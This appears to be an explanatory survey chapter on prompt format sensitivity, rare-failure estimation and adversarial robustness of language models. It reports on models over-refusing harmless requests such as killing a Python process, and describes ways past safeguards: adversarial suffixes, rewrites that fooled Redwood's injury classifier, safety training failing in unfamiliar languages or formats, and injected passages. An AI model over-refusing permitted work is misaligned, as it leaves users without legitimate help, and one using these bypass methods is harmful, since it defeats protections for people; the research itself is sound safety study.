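A user who wants to sort film reviews might write the prompt "Review: A dull film. Verdict: negative. Review: I laughed throughout. Verdict: positive. Review: The plot made no sense. Verdict:". The most likely next token is then a verdict, because a verdict follows each earlier review. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt because it contains a few solved examples. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the new case.

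Format sensitivity is a change in a model's answers when the layout or wording of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. Colons, line breaks and capital letters are part of the series of tokens, so they affect the probabilities along with the words of the review. A person would treat "Verdict:" and "VERDICT -" as the same request, but the model receives different tokens, and one version may be much more common in its training text. The layout of a prompt is therefore part of the input format, even if the user chose it without thinking.

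### The spread between layouts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured this by testing a model on the same task in several equivalent layouts and calculating

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

If a model gets 74%, 71%, 68% and 52% of the answers right in four layouts, the spread between the best and worst results is 22 percentage points. Testing more layouts can raise the spread but never lower it. The standard deviation, which uses all four results, is 8.5 points.

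The team wrote a small grammar to generate the layouts. Each field in a prompt had a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a space for the text. The grammar varied the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of the labels and the numbering of the options, but kept the examples, their order and the wording the same.

Sclar and colleagues tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points for every version of LLaMA-2 they tested. The largest spread, 76 points, came from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They also searched 320 layouts with GPT-3.5. To limit the cost, their program didn't try every layout on every question. It tested layouts on small batches of questions and ran most of its tests on the layouts that looked best or worst. The median spread for GPT-3.5 was 6.4 points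 and the largest was 56.

The effect persisted in larger models, with more examples, and after instruction tuning (further training on written requests). A layout that suited one model often did not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one layout, a different layout reversed the result by at least as much about 14% of the time. Comparing models in a single layout can therefore lead to choosing the wrong one. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the 76-point figure is far from typical.

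### One character between the examples

Newer models could still be sensitive to a smaller change. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including commas, hash signs and line breaks, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, depending on the character. The team could put any of the models it compared in first place by choosing the character.

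GPT-4o had an even larger spread, 45.6 points. It got 78.6% right when "@" separated the examples and 33.0% when "?" did. It averaged 69.3% over all the characters, so most of them worked far better than the question mark. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Model size didn't help either. On a test of everyday knowledge, the spread was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 and 29.1 for the 8-billion version.

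Su and colleagues looked for a cause in the attention heads, the parts of a language model that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They used a dictionary task in which the model had to look up the answer in the examples. With a good separator, the heads gave more weight to the tokens the model needed. A poor separator may therefore make it harder for a model to use its examples. When the prompt stated which character separated the examples, Qwen's accuracy on MMLU rose by 14.2 points.

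### Why wording and layout affect the answer

The order of the examples can matter even with a good separator. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, describes three biases that earlier researchers had found in few-shot prompts. A model tends to repeat the most common answer among the examples, the last answer, and words that are common in general. Because of the bias towards the last answer, moving one example to the end can change the result.

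A method called contextual calibration measures these biases by testing the model on an input with no content. An engineer puts "N/A" where the review should be and records the probability the model gives each answer. Suppose it gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3, and then gives them 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Dividing the real review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.86 and 1.33, or 39% and 61% after rescaling, so the corrected answer is "negative".

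According to Su and colleagues, earlier work found that the best order of examples for one model often doesn't suit another. They also cite a study in which models that could process hundreds of examples became much less sensitive to the order.

On multiple-choice questions, a language model can favour a particular letter or position. If a model gives A a little extra probability whatever A stands for, it will do better on a test where A is often correct. Engineers can estimate the bias by shuffling the options of a few questions, then subtract it from the model's answers to the rest.

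A prompt can also create such a bias without mentioning the options. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions on subjects unrelated to the task, such as tone, rituals or personas. A program kept the instructions that changed the answers most in the intended direction, and the model wrote variations on them. Some instructions about being first made models choose option A more often than a direct command to pick the first answer did.

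Other unrelated instructions raised accuracy. Over seven tests, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with them, compared with 59.8% when the prompt asked it to think step by step and 68.0% with prompts another program had optimised for each test. But with the standard prompts, the model got only 47% to 83% of primary-school maths problems right. These scores are low for a 27-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may have come from giving answers in a form the scoring program recognised. On a 0.8-billion-parameter model, the unrelated instructions did slightly worse than the step-by-step prompt.

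Some prompts fail because of a single token. Engineers choose a model's vocabulary before they train it, often using a different collection of text from the training data. The vocabulary can therefore include tokens that hardly occur in training, which leaves the model almost no examples to learn from. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found dozens of these tokens in the GPT-3 family. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. When they asked a model to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". Ordinary prompts rarely contain such tokens, so they can't explain why a prompt works better with a comma than with a question mark.

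Frequent sequences of words affect far more prompts. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of them correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

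Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

P(answer | prompt) is proportional to P(answer) × P(prompt | answer)

Suppose the coded message fits the correct sentence nine times better than a similar wrong one, but the wrong sentence is twenty times more common in ordinary text. The wrong sentence is then more likely, by 20 to 9. A model that decoded perfectly would give the wrong sentence zero probability, so how common a sequence is matters most when a model is unsure how to read its input.

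Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, suggest why a model's answers can depend on style even when the request is clear. In text written by people, small differences in tone or word choice often go with differences in mood, personality or social setting. A model trained on that text predicts it better by using these clues. On this account, style is a shortcut, like grass in pictures of cows. When two people ask for the same thing in different styles, the model may give them different answers because different kinds of writer usually received different kinds of reply in the training text.

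### The objection that scoring causes the differences

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Some scoring programs search the output for exact wording and miss correct answers phrased differently. Others compare the probabilities the model gives to each option's letter and count the highest as its choice, without letting it write an answer. If the model would have begun its reply with "The answer is" instead of a letter, those probabilities may be a poor guide to the option it would have named.

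The team gave seven models questions from six test collections, each in 12 wordings. They scored the answers by the usual rigid methods where these existed, and also had a second language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The table shows results for multiple-choice science questions. Ranking agreement is 1 when the models rank in the same order under two wordings and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

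| Result | Rigid scoring | Second model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 28 points | 0.5 points |
| Agreement in ranking four open models, ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Agreement in ranking four open models, OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Agreement in ranking four open models, GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On a set of maths problems, scoring answers with an ordinary program gave results as stable as scoring them with a second model, because the program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression. Careful scoring therefore matters more than using a second model.

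This objection weakens the largest figures from 2023. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the options, and the spreads were even higher when they looked for exact matches. Their results show that layout changes a model's probabilities, but a user who let the model write freely might have seen far less difference. Scoring may also account for some of the effect of separators. GPT-4o's 33% with the question mark could partly reflect correct answers that were marked wrong because they came in an unexpected form. It is less clear how scoring could explain the shift in the attention heads.

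Human judges in Hua and colleagues' study still found some sensitivity to wording. They assessed the answers to 50 questions from each collection in all 12 wordings. For 27% of the questions, the model was right in some wordings and wrong in others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. The models always chose their most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences.

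Average accuracy can stay almost constant while individual results change, because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test right in one wording and questions 11 to 90 in another. It scores 80% both times, so the spread in accuracy is zero, but the result changes on 20 questions. A researcher comparing models can often ignore these changes, but they matter to someone who asks a single question in a single wording.

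Sadrieh found the same pattern in four open models. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example. A phrasing that helped with one question could hurt with another, so finding one good prompt would not remove that kind of error.

Kunievsky and Evans measured consistency without using correct answers at all. They split the variation in a model's answers into three parts:

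total variation = differences between requests + differences between phrasings of one request + remaining randomness

If a model responds to what people want, its answers should vary a lot between different requests and little between phrasings of the same request. Researchers produced different phrasings by translating each prompt through a series of languages and back into English. Among five Llama and Gemma models, differences between requests usually accounted for a larger share of the variation in the larger models, but the improvement was uneven and often modest. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing.

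Models that take pictures as well as text are also sensitive to wording. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested ten of them with 61 prompts and found that accuracy could change by up to 15%. They checked two models' replies by hand and found that their program had extracted the chosen letter correctly at least 99.3% of the time, so rigid matching is an unlikely cause for those two. But some prompts changed more than the wording. One told the model to act as a careless student, and another claimed that option A had a 25% chance of being correct. Such prompts may well give a model good reason to answer differently.

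### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

In the reading tests of 2017, a distracting sentence at the end of a paragraph could lead a model to the wrong answer. Similar additions affect models that solve maths problems. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) cites two relevant studies. Shi and colleagues (2023) found that irrelevant context systematically distracts language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that changing names in primary-school word problems, or adding irrelevant clauses to them, lowered accuracy even for the strongest models of the time.

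One of the 2024 problems asks how many kiwis a man picked over three days. He picked 44 on the first day, 58 on the second and twice the first day's number on the third, for a total of 190. The altered version adds that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so a model may have learned to use all of them. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models tested, though it fell much less for OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering.

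These errors are unlikely to be scoring mistakes, because the correct answer is a single number. However, the added clause changes more than the layout. A reader might wonder whether the small kiwis should count, and a teacher who mentioned them might have meant something by it. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drop as evidence that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. A narrower conclusion is that the models had learned a rule about how people write exam problems and applied it to problems that didn't follow it.

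### Medical questions

People describe the same medical condition in many ways. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reviews earlier tests in which models handled some changes to their input well and others badly. In one test, three letter-level errors left GPT-4's score unchanged, but adding distracting sentences to clinical questions cut Mistral's performance by 38% and LLaMA2-7B's by 20%, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more stable. In another, changing the order of the answer options lowered GPT-4's performance by about 2.8%.

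Alkaeed also altered medical exam questions. In one example, a 72-year-old smoker has a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. A model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but chose fluid in the lungs after the sentence structure was changed. These results are weak evidence about medical models in general, because the models were old and some automatic replacements changed the meaning of the question. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" preserves the meaning, but "stethoscope" is not a synonym for "auscultation", the act of listening to the body.

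Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) tested more natural changes in *The Medium is the Message*. They took messages from patients and added typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain phrases or dramatic language, without changing the clinical facts. They then asked four language models, among other things, whether the patient should manage the problem at home. The changes made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to recommend this. An anxious or hurried patient might write this way, so the error could affect some groups more than others. A typing error seems no reason to consider a visit less necessary, although the style of a message can tell a doctor something about the patient.

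All of these tests gave the model a complete description of the case. In a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when members of the public describe the case themselves. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in Britain each had to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

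| Who assessed the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full text | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. In the conversations the researchers examined, users often left out important symptoms, and some didn't follow correct suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to rest in a dark room.

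Format sensitivity accounts for only part of this gap. If a message leaves out a symptom, even a model unaffected by wording would lack the facts. The trial resembles the case of the exam-trained model, whose questions always contained everything it needed. A doctor would ask about the missing symptom, but a model that has learned mainly from complete questions may answer at once. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may ask more questions, but a good score on written cases is not enough to show that they will help patients.

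### Training on several formats

Users can reduce format sensitivity without changing the model by asking a question in several ways and taking the most common answer. This takes several times as much computation, and it doesn't help when most of the phrasings lead to the same error. Rewriting the prompt can replace one kind of error with another. Simpson and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases under an invented set of rules for certifying spacecraft crews and equipment, and it wrongly rejected seven applicants. When the prompt explained how to avoid this mistake, the model wrongly rejected four but wrongly accepted 20, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

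Other researchers change the training instead. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions. They paraphrased each question three times in each format, and counted it as solved in that format if the model got at least two of the three right. They trained the nine-billion-parameter model GLM4-9B on some of the questions and tested it on others.

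| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Extra multiple-choice questions only | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all four formats, chosen for inconsistent answers | 90.2% | 17.8% |
| All questions in all four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% |

Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised accuracy on that format but didn't raise the share of questions solved in all four formats. This supports the view that the gain came from the variety of formats, not the amount of training. Rewriting less than a third of the questions produced most of the gain.

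Format sensitivity doesn't explain all of the low figures in the last column, because the formats also differ in difficulty. Random guessing would solve half of the true-or-false questions, while an open question offers no options to choose from. A stricter comparison uses only the questions that the model solved by filling in the blank, its hardest format. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, the model solved 49% of these in every format before training, 60% after training on all four formats, and 53% after extra multiple-choice training. The advantage of varied formats is therefore smaller by this measure.

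The benefit also shrank on unfamiliar material. On a separate collection of hard reasoning problems, training on all four formats raised accuracy from 23.4% to 24.6% on open questions and by about 0.1 percentage points on true-or-false questions. Model size mattered more. GLM4-32B, a larger version, solved 26.0% of the original test questions in all four formats before the extra training and 31.1% after it.

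Sadrieh studied why training on several phrasings works less well than one might expect. At each step, the training algorithm calculates a gradient for each phrasing, which indicates how to adjust the model's parameters, and then averages the gradients. For 57% of the parameters, at least two gradients indicated changes in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

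Suppose training on four phrasings of a question would change one parameter by +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5. The average change is only +0.1. Sadrieh's methods find the direction that most of the phrasings share and average only the changes in that direction, which gives +0.3. On models where training could adjust every parameter, the methods nearly halved the variation for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Just mixing phrasings raised accuracy more but didn't reliably reduce the variation. The thesis covers only four models from two families, and nobody has yet shown that the methods work on the largest models.

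### Frontier models in 2026

The best evidence that strong models have become less sensitive to wording comes from a law school entrance test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions with three prompts. One asked only for the answer, one described an expert and a method, and one required a single-letter answer.

| Model | Simple question | Expert and method | Single letter |
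|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference either. The three leading models got almost everything right, so their scores had little room to vary. But the small model in the last row was far from perfect, and its accuracy hardly changed either. All eight models work through a question before answering, which may make the exact form of the request matter less. Ku also found that a small test can exaggerate sensitivity. On 77 questions, another small model's accuracy rose from 53% to 70% when the prompt required a single letter, but the difference disappeared on the 1,037 questions.

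These results come from 2025 models answering a familiar kind of exam question. Newer models have shown larger effects on longer or less familiar inputs. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, which had not yet been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on facts about thousands of invented places, guilds and creatures. Each model received the same facts as headed lists, plain lines, prose or tables. Recall was almost perfect in every layout up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between the best and worst layouts. The best layout for one combination of model and length could be the worst for another.

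The models didn't invent an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts that were missing from the text. As the text approached the maximum length a model could process, refusals to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. A refusal is easier for a user to notice than a confident wrong answer.

Wording also affects tasks with no correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores how far the result departs from life on Earth. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across six wordings. Both it and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest with a prompt that used the words "picture" and "organism". The models wrote only ten answers for each alternative wording, and the request itself may have changed slightly, since "organism" may suggest something stranger than "creature".

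On nine legal tasks, Simpson and colleagues found GPT-5.4 and two other leading models less accurate than a rule-based program. They attribute most of GPT-5.4's larger shortfalls to its sensitivity to prompt format. The three researchers work for Aethis, which developed the program, so they have an interest in showing that language models are unreliable. They also found that results could change even when the prompt stayed the same. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% under the same model name, with no announced update. Companies may therefore have to retest a prompt even if they have changed nothing.

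## From 2022: training language models against rare and serious failures

From 2022, researchers tried to train rare and serious failures out of language models and to estimate how many remained. Getting 99% of answers right is very good on an exam, but even one failure in a million answers may be too many if it does severe harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test collections usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

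### What a clean test can show

Suppose a model fails on a random input with probability p. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n. After n trials with no failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug researchers use the same rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the absence of a side effect doesn't mean that the drug never causes it.

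After 3,000 trials without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If the model were used a million times a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need three million trials without a failure, and someone would have to check every output.

The limit holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests, and n must be counted separately for each subgroup of inputs. If 30 of the 3,000 test questions were in Portuguese, the model could still fail on about 10% of Portuguese questions. If none were, the test gives no limit for Portuguese. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that distribution shift, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common.

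The count also depends on what testers call a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. It compares three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus other answers that did not refuse, and all of these plus gibberish. Two models with similar scores on an ordinary safety test can differ tenfold or more in expected failures.

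### Estimating rates that random tests miss

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same request might get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, instead of recording one answer per query. If n queries have the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

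1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probability among the queries rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. With each tenfold increase in queries, the logarithm of that probability moves towards zero by roughly the same factor.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million of causing a serious failure, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so looking at queries that are ten times rarer shrinks the logarithm's magnitude by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives −6.1, so one query in 10,000 should have a probability of at least 0.2%. For one query in 100,000, the forecast is 1.7%. A developer could thus predict a serious failure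 from a test that produced none.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests, some based on only 100 queries, the average error in forecasting the riskiest query was about a factor of 50. About a third of those forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. The method assumes that queries after deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. The team generated its queries with a model and did not test attackers who adapt their queries to the answers.

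Another approach makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, take sample answers from an unsafe model and calculate how likely the model under test would be to give the same answers. The estimate is the average of

h(o) · P(o) / Q(o)

where h(o) is 1 if the answer o is harmful and 0 if not, P(o) is its probability under the tested model, and Q(o) is its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose that 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and that each is 5,000 times less likely from the tested model. The estimate is then 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the tested model itself would most likely include no harmful ones, and the 3/n rule would then give a limit of only 0.6%. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are indeed enough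 to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 for a given query.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not use a second model. They pause partly written answers, use the model's internal numbers to judge which ones seem to be heading towards the rare event, and devote more of their samples to those.

### The injury experiment

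In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, tried to train a system until it almost never made one particular mistake. They chose a task simple enough for ordinary people to recognise a failure. The system received three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody got hurt.

The injury stood in for a catastrophe. A sentence counted as injurious if its most natural reading introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted as injuries. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and it had to have started by the end of the sentence.

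A language model trained on fan fiction wrote the new sentence, and a classifier estimated the probability that the sentence contained an injury. If that probability was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the language model tried again, up to 100 times. A catastrophic failure meant that the classifier let through a sentence containing an injury.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about 10% of them injurious. The team then attacked it in three rounds, and people labelled the new examples each time:

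1. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier rated as safe. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful stories, and the team kept paraphrases that the classifier still rated as safe. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier. It also listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. This added 4,904.

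The procedure follows the min-max objective used for images, but people did most of the searching for inputs that made the model fail, and they could write any text instead of staying within a perturbation budget.

The team could set the threshold very low, so the system discarded any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. This meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless sentences. But people who compared the filtered results with unfiltered ones found them almost equally good, because the language model could write another sentence whenever one was rejected.

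| Measure | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected in the same test | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered sentences | 3.0 | 2.2 |

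Training doubled the time people needed to find a failure, but it made no noticeable difference on ordinary stories. The failure rate there fell from 3.0 to 2.2 in 100,000, which is well within the margin of error because both figures rest on two missed sentences. At the lower rate, a system used a million times a day would fail 22 times a day. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to the strict threshold, which the first classifier also had.

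The failures that contractors found after training seemed milder. One of the worst failures of the first classifier made it clear that a character had lost a hand, while one of the worst of the last classifier only implied that someone's father had died earlier. But only one researcher rated the failures, using ten examples per classifier. The contractors were also asked to get the lowest possible score for a sentence that still counted as injurious, which led them to borderline cases rather than the worst failures.

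After publication, a member of the team looked for a blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. The text explicitly described a man's eyes exploding and him dying instantly, followed by a jumble of phrases about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. In September 2022, the Redwood Research team wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that they had fallen well short of their aim and that their first announcement had been too positive.

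They also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot signs of their own attacks. Similarly, the network that Nguyen and colleagues retrained on fooling images had apparently learned to recognise the image generator's style. Another check showed that the classifier had learned little about the attacks' content. With the threshold at 50% instead of 0.2%, it let through more than 99% of a set of tool-assisted rewrites, although about two thirds of them were injurious.

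Redwood Research did not consider this a fair test of what adversarial training can do. The classifier was small, and the team had updated it only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The team proposed retraining the classifier after each of many small batches of examples and rewarding contractors for finding more blatant failures.

### Understanding more than the training covers

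The injury classifier often failed because it did not understand the story. Redwood Research distinguished such failures from catastrophes that require skill, such as breaking into a computer system. A model too weak to break in can't do so by accident, and the team expected that a capable model could easily refrain. That was speculation, and it assumes that what the model has learned about refraining applies in every situation where it has the skill.

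That assumption may not hold for language models. They first learn to predict text from an enormous collection that covers many languages, subjects and layouts. Developers then use a much smaller and more uniform set of examples for behavioural training, which teaches the models how to respond to users and which requests to refuse. A model can therefore understand a request in a format that its behavioural training hardly covered, and answer it as if that training had never happened. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this mismatched generalization, meaning that safety training fails to extend to a domain where the model is capable.

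This kind of failure can become more likely as models improve. A model that can't read a language will give a useless answer to a dangerous request written in it. Once a newer model can read the language, it needs behavioural training that works in that language too. Developers can add examples in each format they know about, but the earlier experiments with text suggest this may help mainly with those formats. Most research on format sensitivity, by comparison, used questions where the worst result was a wrong answer.

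### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Behavioural training can also cause the opposite misreading, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it contains alarming words. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. XSTest, a collection from 2023, contains 250 safe prompts of this general kind and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Llama 2, when run with its developers' standard instructions, refused more than a third of the safe prompts. On OR-Bench, a much larger collection from 2024, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

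These refusals resemble the errors on HANS, where models treated shared words as a sign of shared meaning. Words like "kill" and "bomb" are probably more common in the requests that a model learns to refuse, so the model can use them as a shortcut. Adding examples of harmless requests with the same words should weaken this shortcut, but the model could then learn a new one from the way those examples are written.

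When dangerous material is rare, most of what even a fairly accurate filter rejects can be harmless. In Ziegler and colleagues' ordinary test, only 2,447 of 100,033 sentences were injurious. The final classifier caught all but two of them, but it also rejected 24.5% of the harmless sentences, or about 23,900. About nine in ten of the rejected sentences were therefore harmless. These mistaken rejections did little harm because the story system could replace a rejected sentence with another. But a person whose medical question is refused has to reword it or go without an answer.

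### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether larger, more capable models are also harder to fool. Their models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were binary classification, such as deciding whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. The main attack added ten tokens to the end of a text and used gradients to improve them step by step. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

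Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in the Pythia family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say whether the first word of a prompt was longer than the second.

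Adversarial training worked much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers trained in a similar way generally lose some accuracy. The language models also resisted a stronger version of the same attack.

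All the training attacks came at the end of the text, and the models did less well when the added tokens appeared elsewhere. When the tokens came nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, but small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. Jia and Liang found a similar problem in 2017: a model trained with distracting sentences at the end of a paragraph did poorly when those sentences came first.

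Attackers can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues calculated how much an attacker needs to fool the spam classifier 2% of the time. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. Attacks on larger models required more computation, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. But the team found this trend in classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and did only limited tests on models that write their own answers.

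### Longer reasoning

A defender can also let the model work longer on each answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to make them answer either 42 or the correct result plus one.

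As the models spent more computation on reasoning, the attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The team had not trained the models against these attacks or told them what to expect. That is an advantage over adversarial training, which requires developers to know roughly what attackers will do. In some tests, the attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned a little more, before the success rate fell, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instruction at all.

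The results were less clear when the rule was vague. Attackers often found a way to word requests related to wrongdoing so that an answer did not clearly break the rules, and in some settings extra reasoning did not reduce their success. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix a law full of loopholes. They also note that the model must be able to separate instructions from other text and must know the rules it is supposed to apply, and that longer reasoning provides neither.

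*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation for reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most. Less robust models benefited when the researchers reduced the attack budget, which kept the inputs closer to the training data. If this holds generally, longer reasoning can help a model handle an unusual combination of familiar parts, but it will do little for an input whose parts are unfamiliar, which may be where the model most needs help.

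*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also became more robust with longer reasoning, as long as attackers could not see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear. If each step had a one in 1,000 chance of containing dangerous information, a chain of 100 steps would contain some about 10% of the time, even if the final answer was a refusal. Developers can hide the reasoning, but Wu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes extract it, and that models that use tools while they reason remain vulnerable even when it is hidden.

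## How a misreading becomes a catastrophe: cases from 2018 to 2026

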